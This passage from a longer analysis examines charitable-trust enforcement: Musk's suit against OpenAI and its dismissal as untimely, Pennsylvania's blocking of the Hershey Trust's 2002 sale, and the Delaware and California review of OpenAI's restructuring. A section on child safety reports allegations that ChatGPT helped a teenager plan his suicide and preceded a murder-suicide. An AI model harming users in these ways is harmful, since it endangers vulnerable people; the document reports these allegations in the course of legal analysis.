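Musk's charitable-trust claim was more successful. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, because she considered it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a trust. But she accepted in a footnote that he had standing as a settlor, and she offered an early trial. She also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit.

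Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

OpenAI argued in its October 2025 motion that every donor to a charity expects it to pursue its stated mission, so almost any donor could sue if that expectation were enough to create a trust. The company also argued that no California court had adopted the Restatement's broader rule for settlors.

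Gonzalez Rogers rejected these arguments in January 2026. She found that California courts regularly look to the newest version of the Restatement for guidance. She also found that the intermediaries made no difference, since they had passed the money on as Musk advised. She worried that a contrary ruling would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. On the purpose of the gifts, she noted that a donation to a hospital for medical research can create a trust even though the hospital already does research. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached his two terms.

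OpenAI's objection still has some force. A gift for medical research stops a hospital from spending the money on a parking garage, but Musk's terms mostly repeated what OpenAI had already said publicly about itself. A higher court could well disagree with the trial judge, and California's own courts don't have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of state law.

### The verdict of May 2026

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. By then, Fortune (2026) reported, Musk was pursuing only claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could reject its findings. Musk wanted about $150 billion redirected to charity, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure.

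The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. The charitable-trust claim had a three-year limit, and he filed his lawsuit in August 2024. He said the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI answered that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019.

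On May 18, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own that day and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for helping with the alleged breach.

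William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, insisted that the decision was "substantive" because it meant Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The decision may be some evidence of Musk's motives, but neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether his gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have ruled. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that Gonzalez Rogers expected the appeal to be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. OpenAI could also use an appeal to revive its argument that Musk never had standing.

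For now, a donor's right to sue OpenAI over its mission rests on one trial judge's rulings, so it is much less secure than that of the attorneys general.

### Whether the deadline would bind an attorney general

The jury's finding about Musk almost certainly would not prevent an attorney general from suing. The jury decided when Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue. An attorney general would be suing on the public's behalf and under a different deadline. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property.

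If the limitations period began with the announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019, California has until March 2029 to challenge that step. It could challenge the October 2025 restructuring as late as 2035. Lawyers could argue about the starting dates, but California's promise not to oppose the restructuring would probably be a bigger obstacle than the time limit.

### The argument over wider standing

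People who want more private lawsuits can point to the Hershey alumni. An attorney general may be too busy to act, may not want to, or may have approved the action that needs to be challenged. The Restatement supports letting settlors sue because doing so honors donors' reasonable expectations and improves enforcement.

Private lawsuits can also bring out facts. Through Musk's case, the public learned that Brockman had written privately in 2017 that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". An OpenAI witness testified that the 2019 transfer covered "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and that the for-profit arm's profit cap was above $250 billion. In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. All of this would help anyone judging the restructuring, but Gonzalez Rogers's order describing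 it came about three months after both states let the deal go ahead.

The main objection to wider standing is that it would let the wrong people sue, such as competitors. A competitor can benefit even from a lawsuit it loses, because the case takes up executives' time and unsettles investors. In April 2026, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). Musk had asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, which answers the complaint that he wanted the money for himself, but his company xAI could still have gained from a weakened OpenAI.

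Legal costs are a more serious worry for ordinary charities than for OpenAI, which could afford two large law firms and a three-week trial. A small museum sued by one angry, wealthy donor might have to give in, whatever the merits of the case. Private lawsuits can also hinder the state's oversight. The dissenting judges in the Hershey alumni's 2005 case warned that letting the association sue would interfere with the attorney general's duties. If donors could reopen every settlement, charities would have less reason to settle with the state.

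It's hard to bar rivals from suing without also excluding many of the people who can afford to. Few individuals could fund a case against a company as rich as OpenAI, and many of those few have investments or businesses of their own in AI.

The five-part test from the Hershey case looks like a reasonable compromise, even though Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed the decision that used it. Most of the public still couldn't sue, but a judge rather than the attorney general would decide whether the attorney general was doing enough. Musk might well have failed the test in 2024, when two states were already looking into OpenAI's plans. A disinterested donor who sued after both states had stopped looking into them would be more likely to pass.

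## What do the Hershey Trust disputes show?

The Hershey Trust controls a large public company and has dealt with Pennsylvania's attorneys general for decades, so it is a useful test of this kind of oversight. It exists to run a boarding school for poor children in the town of Hershey. In 2002, the attorney general stopped the trust from selling the chocolate company that pays for the school. Between 2010 and 2016, later attorneys general investigated the trustees and pressed several to leave.

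### How a school came to control a chocolate company

Milton Hershey, the company's founder, had no children. In 1918, nine years after founding the school and three years after his wife died, he gave its trust almost everything he owned, including company stock worth $60 million. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008), a study of the trust by two law professors, says the public learned of the gift five years later from the New York Times.

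Hershey chose a small trust company he owned as trustee, and its directors also managed the school. In his will, he left the trust company's shares to the school trust. The trust therefore owns its own trustee, and no outside shareholder can vote the directors out.

By 2002, the trust held about 32 percent of the chocolate company's shares but 77 percent of the votes, because one of the company's two classes of stock carries extra votes. Federal law normally stops a private foundation from keeping so large a stake in a business. The trust is exempt because it counts as a "supporting organization", a charity that exists to support another one. Klick and Sitkoff say Congress evidently created that exemption partly for Hershey.

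The trust was worth $5.8 billion in July 2002, and 57 percent of that was Hershey stock. It was taking a lot of risk for no extra expected return. If ten stocks have the same expected return and variance, and their returns are independent, an investor who splits money equally among them has the same expected return as one who buys a single stock, but a tenth of the variance. The school's money depended heavily on one company, and so on the price of cocoa.

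### The attempted sale of 2002

The attorney general's office helped start the process that it later stopped. In December 2001, after the technology bubble burst and Enron collapsed, the office reportedly urged the trustees to diversify, but it did not recommend selling the whole company. The trustees considered having the company buy back some of the trust's shares, but decided to look for a buyer instead.

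The Wall Street Journal broke the story on July 25, 2002. The trustees said in a press release quoted by Education Week (2002) that they had a fiduciary duty to diversify and protect the trust's assets. The company's chief executive told employees the news with tears in his eyes and said publicly that he disagreed.

Hershey is a company town, and residents expected a buyer to close the factories. They held a "Derail the Sale" rally and put up yard signs criticizing the Hershey Trust. Six former trustees opposed the sale. So did Attorney General Mike Fisher, the Republican candidate for governor that November, and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell.

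Fisher met several trustees on August 6 and asked them to diversify some other way. They discussed it for a day and decided to keep pursuing a sale. On August 12, he asked the Orphans' Court, the county court that supervises trusts, to require its approval for any sale. On August 23, he asked for an injunction to stop the trustees from committing to a buyer in the meantime.

His main witness, former company chief executive Richard Zimmerman, predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and then close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the main Hershey factory, which was almost a century old. The trust's investment adviser testified that its portfolio was twice as risky as a typical university's, but admitted that the school had never run short of money. Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction on September 4, the day after the hearing.

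The trustees still collected bids. The Wm. Wrigley Jr. Company offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered about $75 a share. By the time the trustees met on September 17, their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his house. They argued for ten hours and announced just before midnight that they had voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

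The next day, an appeals court upheld the injunction four to one. In October, Morgan lifted it but ordered the trustees to notify the attorney general promptly in writing if they ever planned to sell control again. In November, Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue. Their four replacements all came from central Pennsylvania. Fisher had run television advertisements claiming he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, but he lost the election by almost ten points.

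### What the courts left undecided

Pennsylvania's courts never ruled on whether the sale was lawful. They decided only that the trustees should wait.

Morgan doubted that the trustees needed the money. In 1999, they had told his court that the school had more income than it could use and had saved about $750 million of it, and they had asked to spend some on a research institute. He also pointed out that Pennsylvania had never required trusts as old as this one to diversify, and he wondered whether an immediate higher price was a fair exchange for permanently giving up control.

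More broadly, Morgan reasoned that the attorney general represents the public, which benefits from a charitable trust, and so may ask whether a trustee's decision harms the public even if the trust's own rules allow it. On this view, the attorney general could properly consider the jobs of people who had nothing to do with the school.

The appeals court avoided this question. In *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, Colins (2002) called it important but said the court had only to check whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds". The court found that he did, because the sale would be irreversible and would end the case before anyone had decided it.

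Judge Dante Pellegrini dissented. He noted that the deed gave the trustees and the school's managers sole authority over investments. In his view, the attorney general could enforce the Hersheys' wishes but could not use the trust to pursue another public goal. He thought Fisher should have waited for an agreement and then challenged its terms. Otherwise, he warned, the attorney general could join in the decisions of every charity in the state. Three years later, Pellegrini wrote the opinion that briefly let the school's alumni sue.

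Pellegrini seems to have had the better legal argument. Fisher would also have lost little by waiting, since a merger this size usually takes months to close after signing. But a signed deal would have been harder to stop politically, and it would have given Wrigley rights of its own.

### Pennsylvania's new law

The legislature soon took Fisher's side. On November 6, 2002, the governor signed an amendment, which Fisher's office had begun drafting in August, to the state's law on trust investments. As Klick and Sitkoff describe it, the amendment did three things:

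- Trustees of a charitable trust must consider how their investment decisions would affect a community where the trust's business is a major employer.
- Before they sell a controlling stake in a public company that the trust's founder gave them, they must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in Pennsylvania.
- If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary. They have to show that it would keep the company viable and also either prevent a significant loss of trust assets or protect the charitable purpose.

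The last of these matters most because it reverses the usual burden of proof. The trustees have to persuade a judge that the sale is necessary, and they have to meet a higher standard of proof than most civil cases require. Trustees of a healthy company could rarely do this, even with an excellent offer, so the law comes close to banning a sale.

The State Senate's majority leader explained that "we have to be active and protect our economic assets". They were, of course, the school's assets.

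### What blocking the sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used the company's share price to estimate the damage. Their method, an event study, measures how much a piece of news moved a share price after allowing for whatever the rest of the market did that day. They first used the 100 trading days before the announcement to work out how Hershey's shares usually moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

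expected return = λ + φ × market return

Here λ is a constant and φ measures how strongly Hershey's shares followed the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. On July 25, Hershey's shares rose 25.3 percent when the formula predicted a fall of 0.2 percent, so the abnormal return was 25.5 percent.

They chose three main dates: the day the news broke, the day of the injunction, and the first trading day after the trustees gave up. The percentages in the table below are theirs. Each dollar amount is the percentage multiplied by the company's market value at the previous day's close, then by the trust's 32 percent share.

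| Date in 2002 | News | Abnormal return | All shareholders | The trust's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Trustees plan to sell | +25.5% | +$2.2 billion | +$700 million |
| September 4 | Judge grants the injunction | −4.7% | −$490 million | −$160 million |
| September 18 | Trustees have abandoned the sale | −11.8% | −$1.2 billion | −$380 million |

Klick and Sitkoff's own headline figures are higher. They estimate that blocking the sale destroyed $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, of which the trust lost $850 million. They got there by taking 25.5 percent of $10.7 billion, which was the company's market value after the jump. But a percentage gain has to apply to the starting value. There were about 137 million shares, and they closed at $62.50 the day before, so the company was worth about $8.5 billion:

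$8.5 billion × 25.5% ≈ $2.2 billion

$2.2 billion × 32% ≈ $700 million

The share price rose by $15.80 that day, and multiplying that by 137 million shares also gives about $2.2 billion. The corrected loss is smaller, but it is still about 12 percent of everything the trust owned, or roughly $55,000 for each resident of Hershey.

The drop in September was smaller than the jump on July 25, probably because investors had been losing confidence in the sale for weeks. Klick and Sitkoff therefore treat the July jump as the cleaner measure.

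The jump was almost certainly not a coincidence, because it was about 21 times the typical size of Hershey's daily abnormal returns. Three competitors also rose unusually on July 25, which suggests that other news was helping the industry, but adjusting for them only reduces Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6 percent. The injunction result is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard when Klick and Sitkoff compared it with 600 randomly chosen days.

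"Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control" concludes that the trustees had supervised the company poorly. If they had already been using their votes to make it as valuable as possible, news of a sale should not have raised its share price. The attorney general then went to court to stop the sale, and the company stayed under the trust's control.

### How far to trust the estimate

The numbers don't fully support this conclusion. Shares in almost any company jump when someone is about to buy it, often by a fifth or more, because buyers pay extra for control. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the cause of the jump doesn't matter, since the trustees could have had the extra money by selling. That is a fair point about what the school lost, but it is weak evidence that the trustees were bad supervisors, because the same reasoning would mean that nearly every owner who hasn't sold is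 failing.

A one-day price change measures what investors believed that day, and they could have been wrong. The short window is less of a problem here because buyers soon made actual offers. The best, from Wrigley, was $89 a share, well above the July 25 closing price of $78.30. It was worth about $1.2 billion more to the trust than the price before the news. Klick and Sitkoff hesitate to use the bid because Wrigley's managers may have been overpaying to enlarge their company. Even if they were, the school would have had the money, although some of it would have been in Wrigley stock.

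Later events don't settle the matter. In 2007, the trust's chairman complained that Hershey's shares had risen at half the rate of the S&P 500 since January 2002. By the spring of 2023, after allowing for a stock split, they were worth about six times Wrigley's offer, while the index had risen a little less than fivefold. At the end of 2024, they were worth less than four times the offer, and the index had risen nearly sevenfold. (These comparisons leave out dividends.) *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock Into A Trust* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that the trust now has about $23.6 billion. So keeping the shares was not a disaster for the school, but it was a large and unnecessary risk, and how well it turned out depends on the year one checks.

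An event study also assigns no value to control itself, which might have been worth something to the school if Milton Hershey had wanted the trust to keep it. Tritt's *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law* makes a related objection. It argues that Sitkoff's general theory of trusts puts maximizing wealth ahead of what a particular donor wanted. This objection is reasonable in general but doesn't help much here, because the deed gave the trustees full power over investments and never told them to keep the company.

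The hardest question is whether the town's welfare was a proper concern of the trust. Fisher's side could point out that Hershey built the town, put the school there and gave local orphans priority in admission. But the deed reserved the trust's income exclusively for the school, and in 1935 Hershey set up a separate foundation for the education and training of the town's residents. This suggests that he saw the two causes as distinct.

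Even if the town's interests did count, keeping the company was an odd way to serve them. Klick and Sitkoff point out that the trust could have sold its shares, given the entire gain to the town and still been better diversified. The trust's control did not save the jobs either. In 2007, the company announced that it would lay off 1,500 workers, 12 percent of its workforce, and open a factory in Mexico. Wrigley's promise to keep the local factories open might not have lasted either, since Mars bought Wrigley in 2008.

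### Policing the trustees after 2002

The trustees who took over after the failed sale faced a more ordinary controversy, over a property purchase. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former Pennsylvania attorney general who had advised opponents of the sale, became their chairman in 2006. That year, the trust paid $12 million for a struggling golf course, which critics said was far more than it was worth. The attorney general's office opened an inquiry in October 2010, after newspaper reports about the purchase. Tom Corbett, then the attorney general, was running for governor, as Fisher had been, and he won the election.

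The inquiry continued under three later attorneys general, one of them acting. In May 2013, Kathleen Kane ended it without finding wrongdoing. The trust agreed to stricter rules on conflicts of interest, trustees' pay and property purchases.

By early 2016, the office was accusing the trust of breaking that agreement and wanted long-serving trustees out. While the two sides were negotiating, the food company Mondelez offered $23 billion for the chocolate company. The chocolate company's board rejected the bid on June 30. In July, the trust settled with the state. Several trustees agreed to leave, and the trust accepted ten-year limits on service and new limits on pay. Mondelez dropped its pursuit of the company at the end of August.

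Trustees who might have wanted to consider the bid were at the time negotiating with the attorney general over their colleagues' jobs, and under the 2002 law the same office could challenge any sale. In August, a jury convicted Attorney General Kane of perjury in an unrelated case, and she resigned.

Mondelez approached Hershey again in December 2024, after the settlement, and the trust reportedly turned it down because the price was too low.

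These inquiries made the trustees' pay and tenure more reasonable, but they were slow, and the second was needed partly because the first had not worked. The state also dealt mainly with things it could check on paper, such as fees, terms of service and the price of a golf course. Klick and Sitkoff raised an arguably bigger problem. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, although the trust had become far richer.

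### What carries over to a charity with a safety mission

The event study applies least well to AI developers. Suppose OpenAI's shares were already trading publicly, the Foundation announced that it would give up control of the PBC, and the shares rose by 25 percent. By Klick and Sitkoff's reasoning, the Foundation had been supervising the company badly. But investors would also pay more for an AI developer that no charity could stop from releasing a profitable model. The rise might then reflect how much restraint they had expected from the Foundation, and a large rise could mean that its control had been working. The share price alone could not distinguish bad supervision from effective restraint.

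The case for selling is also weaker for the OpenAI Foundation. The Hershey school needed income, which any good set of investments could provide. The foundation needs influence over AI, which the proceeds of a sale could not easily replace. Its diversification problem is much like Hershey's, but its Class N shares let it diversify without giving up control.

An attorney general's ability to stop a sale quickly carries over to nonprofit-controlled AI developers. Fisher got his injunction 12 days after he asked for it, without proving that job losses were certain, because a completed sale could not be undone. The attorney general of Delaware or California could make the same argument if the Foundation tried to give up control. An injunction against the release of a dangerous model would be much harder to get, even though a release can be just as irreversible. Fisher was protecting a trust's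 property, whereas a release is a company's business decision and may not dispose of any charitable property.

Fisher's office encouraged the trustees to diversify, then was fighting their plan less than eight months later. A board that relies on friendly conversations with an attorney general risks a similar reversal, so it should get any assurance in writing. The public also has reason to want written terms, because a charity's written promises are easier to enforce.

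The Hershey case also shows how an attorney general can redefine whom a charity serves. Fisher had to broaden the idea of a charity's beneficiaries to include factory workers as well as orphans. OpenAI's official beneficiaries are all of humanity, which already includes local workers, so an attorney general concerned mostly with jobs in their own state would hardly need to broaden the definition.

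A very rich charity can also lose a great deal without anyone noticing. Hershey's school had more money than it spent, so no pupils lost their places when the sale fell through, and neither Fisher nor the trustees had to justify the outcome to pupils who had been harmed. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are also tiny compared with its wealth, so it could lose billions through bad decisions and still make every grant it had planned.

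Pennsylvania's law might be the most useful model to copy, though for a different purpose. A state could require the board of a safety charity to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that giving up control of an AI developer would serve the charity's mission. This would protect the Foundation's control much better than a rule requiring only notice. It would also make a careless or conflicted board harder to replace through a sale, so the attorney general would have to be more willing to remove bad directors.

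## How did Delaware and California review OpenAI's restructuring?

Delaware and California questioned OpenAI for about a year and then agreed, in October 2025, not to oppose the restructuring. In that time, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, and the stake offered to the nonprofit rose from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion. The promises California obtained are public, as is Delaware's list of the promises it obtained. Neither state appears to have published the financial analysis behind its decision, so it is hard to tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

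### From the first letter to the reversal of May 2025

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to restructure. That month, she wrote to the company's lawyers that her office needed to see the terms of any deal "prior to its consummation", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). She worried that charitable assets might pass to private owners "without due consideration". OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, responded that the nonprofit would receive "full value" for its stake. Both were talking about price in the passages Axios quoted, and control of the company became the main issue only later.

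OpenAI faced more time pressure than the states did. It had two years to convert before investors could reclaim their money, Axios reported. According to Fortune, by the spring of 2025 OpenAI also had to finish converting by year's end to receive the full $40 billion from a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Delaware rarely intervenes in this way. Jennings's spokesperson, Mat Marshall, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) that such interventions usually concern the business activities of nonprofit hospitals. Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, took part in the talks with OpenAI. Jennings also hired lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from the investment bank Moelis & Company.

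Delaware seems to have brought in bankers late in its review. At the end of May 2025, more than seven months into the review, Jennings was still planning to hire a bank to help her value OpenAI's assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI had already agreed by then to keep the nonprofit in control, so Delaware probably won that concession without its own valuation.

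California may have started its review earlier, in the spring of 2024. When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the outcome, his office said the investigation had lasted a year and a half. Public Citizen had been writing to Bonta since January 2024, arguing that the nonprofit no longer controlled anything. CalMatters (2025) reported that Meta, one of OpenAI's largest competitors, also wrote to him in December 2024, urging him to stop the conversion and warning that it could have "seismic implications for Silicon Valley". Meta stood to benefit if OpenAI found it harder to raise money.

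Two public appeals followed in April 2025, the petition from California nonprofits and the open letter from Page Hedley and colleagues. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), the petition was a formal step that would oblige the attorney general to respond. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

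The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI partly credited both offices and also mentioned its conversations with civic leaders. The attorneys general probably mattered most because, unlike the civic leaders, they could sue on the public's behalf. But OpenAI may have conceded less than the headlines suggested. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective, as the newsletter Obsolete reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025).

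### What the critics and OpenAI argued

On May 15, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page reply to the petition. The two groups of critics and the company disagreed about the law, but they disagreed most about what the charity owned.

| Question | The petitioners | Hedley and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the charity's main asset? | The value that OpenAI built up as a nonprofit | Control of the company | A financial stake in the for-profit arm |
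| Has OpenAI misused it? | Yes, for years | Giving up control would misuse it | No |
| Could money make up for lost control? | Largely, if it went to independent charities | No | The nonprofit isn't losing control |
| What should the states do? | Sue, value the assets and move them to other charities | Keep the nonprofit in control | Refuse the petitioners' remedies |

The San Francisco Foundation, one of the petitioners' leaders, made the largest claim, announcing that "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets was at risk. That was roughly the reported value of the entire company, including investors' stakes, so the charity's share must have been smaller.

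The petitioners' more careful argument concerned how OpenAI divided its profits. According to *Petition for Attorney General Action*, Microsoft could take up to 75 percent of the profits until it recovered its investment, then 49 percent until it reached a cap of $92 billion. The nonprofit would get nothing for years and then 2 percent. They argued that a charity whose work mainly enriches investors breaks the rules for tax exemption.

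OpenAI denied that it had breached any charitable trust. Its lawyers argued that the charity's assets were mainly its equity in the for-profit arm, and that nobody had diverted this equity to private use. They said OpenAI gave employees a share in the profits because it could not otherwise have hired the people it needed. They compared OpenAI's structure to Mozilla's, in which a nonprofit controls the company behind the Firefox browser. They also noted that Bonta's office had called the tax questions a matter for the IRS when it turned down Musk's request to sue in the state's name.

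They had a fair point that the petitioners' precedents involved cruder conduct than OpenAI's. In one case, telemarketers raised money for charities under false pretenses. In two others, nonprofits were accused of handing their property to their own members. The petitioners themselves called OpenAI's 2019 structure "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit had kept control. But charitable assets can also reach private hands through a sale at too low a price, so OpenAI's defense depended on valuations that outsiders had not seen, such as the one it cited for the 2019 transfer.

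OpenAI also argued that the petitioners were asking for remedies against a plan that didn't exist, because OpenAI was no longer proposing to strip the nonprofit of control. This was true by May 15, but the petitioners had described the plan correctly when they filed on April 9, as Obsolete pointed out.

The reply mentioned Musk nearly 20 times and suggested that the petitioners were echoing competitors. Orson Aguilar, one of the petitioners' leaders, objected to the implication that they were working with Musk. Hedley's group told Obsolete that it had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors and that none of its signatories worked for one.

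The lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual structure. Obsolete said this contradicted a Bloomberg report that investors wanted more of the October 2024 round than OpenAI had to sell. The two claims could both be true, since some investors may have stayed away while others competed to invest, but in that case the old structure was hardly preventing OpenAI from raising money.

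### Why keeping control did not settle the matter

The May announcement did not satisfy Hedley's group, even though it had argued in *Not for Private Gain* that the nonprofit's control mattered more than any payment. In a follow-up letter on May 12, signed as Not for Private Gain (2025), the group explained that "control" could mean much less in a PBC than it had before.

Under the old arrangement, the for-profit arm was a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose owners can set most of its rules by contract. OpenAI's contract put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit. The nonprofit also managed the LLC through a wholly owned subsidiary.

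The directors of a PBC, by contrast, normally have to weigh profit as well. A controlling shareholder can choose the directors and, in some cases, remove them, but it doesn't run the business. If the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same duty to weigh profit and might make the same decision.

This would also affect the attorneys general, who supervise the nonprofit's board and so have little power over anything that board can't control. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public purpose. The group knew of no reported case in which any had done so.

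Not for Private Gain asked the states to have OpenAI add a duty to put the mission first to the charter of its public benefit corporation (PBC), and to give the nonprofit stronger powers or provide another means of enforcement. In October, the group got part of what it asked for. The charter requires PBC directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, but on other matters, such as what to lobby for, they still balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others affected by the company. The group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the final structure a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

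### The letter on child safety

The review widened in September 2025. Adam Raine, a California high school student, had died by suicide in April, and in August his family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. On September 5, Bonta and Jennings wrote jointly to OpenAI's board about how its products interacted with children. They also raised a murder-suicide that had followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* quotes their statement that OpenAI and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety.

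Sam Altman and other senior executives met Bonta that month. Afterwards, Bonta called Altman "authentically committed" to fixing the problems, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*. OpenAI had announced parental controls after the Raine family sued, and it was working on software to estimate users' ages, but Bonta wanted it to verify them. He also acknowledged that the pending review gave OpenAI a reason besides users' safety to make these changes.

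Attorneys general could have raised the same concerns with any chatbot company under consumer-protection law. With OpenAI, they could also question whether the charity was pursuing its mission, since a board that ignored harm to children would have trouble showing that it was pursuing safe AI for everyone's benefit. They also had leverage during the review because OpenAI badly wanted them to let the restructuring proceed.

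### A possible move and a possible lawsuit

OpenAI also had some leverage, because it could leave California. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed moving if the state blocked the restructuring, and that about $19 billion in funding was at risk. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

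Leaving California would not have solved OpenAI's legal problem. Delaware would have kept its authority over the nonprofit, and California could have argued that it still had a claim to assets built up in the state. The threat to leave was mostly a threat to jobs and tax revenue, which matter to an elected attorney general.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. Around that time, Altman spoke to Bonta by phone. According to Asianet Newsable, which summarized a later Wall Street Journal report, Altman told him that OpenAI wanted to stay and would neither leave nor sue the state if Bonta blocked the deal. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, also called Bonta to stress that OpenAI should stay in the city. According to the same report, California had been ready to sue and held back only after securing several commitments.

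The Journal relied on unnamed people who knew about the talks, and nobody seems to have published a draft complaint. Bonta also stood to benefit from the story, because a settlement looks better if the other side expected to be sued soon. Still, California had the power to sue, and OpenAI negotiated as if the state might do so.

OpenAI signed the California agreement on October 27, and Delaware announced its decision the next day. California Attorney General Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among his main achievements, along with safety and the protection of charitable assets. The California agreement opens with several paragraphs about the company's jobs, office space and tax payments in the state.

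California's authority over the Foundation depends largely on its presence in the state. A move could have weakened the state's supervision, which is a legitimate reason for an attorney general to care where a charity is based. But those opening paragraphs are about economic benefits. The location of a headquarters makes little difference to a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, just as the factory jobs that Pennsylvania protected in 2002 made little difference to Milton Hershey's orphans.

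The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) noted that Bonta's decision came after "a heavy lobbying campaign". Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer, called the result a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The agreement was signed only 17 days after the first formal notice, but the notice followed about a year of questions.

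The petitioners did not get the independent charity they wanted. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people sit on both boards. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, she also worried that other startups would copy the arrangement to avoid taxes.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

Under the 2019 structure, investors and employees could earn profits only up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also had a capped stake, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2 percent. The restructuring removed all the profit caps, and the nonprofit exchanged its capped stake and its right to profits above the cap for 26 percent of the PBC's shares and the warrant for more.

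A simplified comparison shows what this exchange meant. Let V be everything the company ever pays out to its owners, and let C be the total that could be paid before every cap was reached. If V is larger than C, then:

old claim = 0.02 × C + (V − C)

new claim = 0.26 × V

If V is smaller than C, the old claim is 0.02 × V. The two claims are equal when V is about 1.32 times C. The nonprofit is better off with the new shares if V is below that point, and would have been better off with the caps if V is above it.

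OpenAI has not published the total of its caps, but according to testimony in Musk's case, it was above $250 billion. The table uses $1 trillion for illustration. It leaves out the warrant, later share sales and the time investors would have to wait.

| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's old claim | Nonprofit's new claim |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
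| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation's new shares are much better than its old rights if OpenAI becomes a very large company, but much worse if it becomes larger than any company in history. To match the old claim in the last row, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26 percent to about 80 percent.

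Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are. If only the first and last rows were possible, the old rights would be worth more on average whenever the chance of the $5 trillion outcome exceeded about 4 percent. With total caps of $3 trillion, that chance would have to exceed about 14 percent. These cases are invented, but they show why no one can judge whether the price was fair without knowing the caps and the company's own forecasts.

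OpenAI's past statements suggest that the nonprofit's old rights were valuable. When OpenAI set up the caps in 2019, it said that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. By that reasoning, nearly all the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

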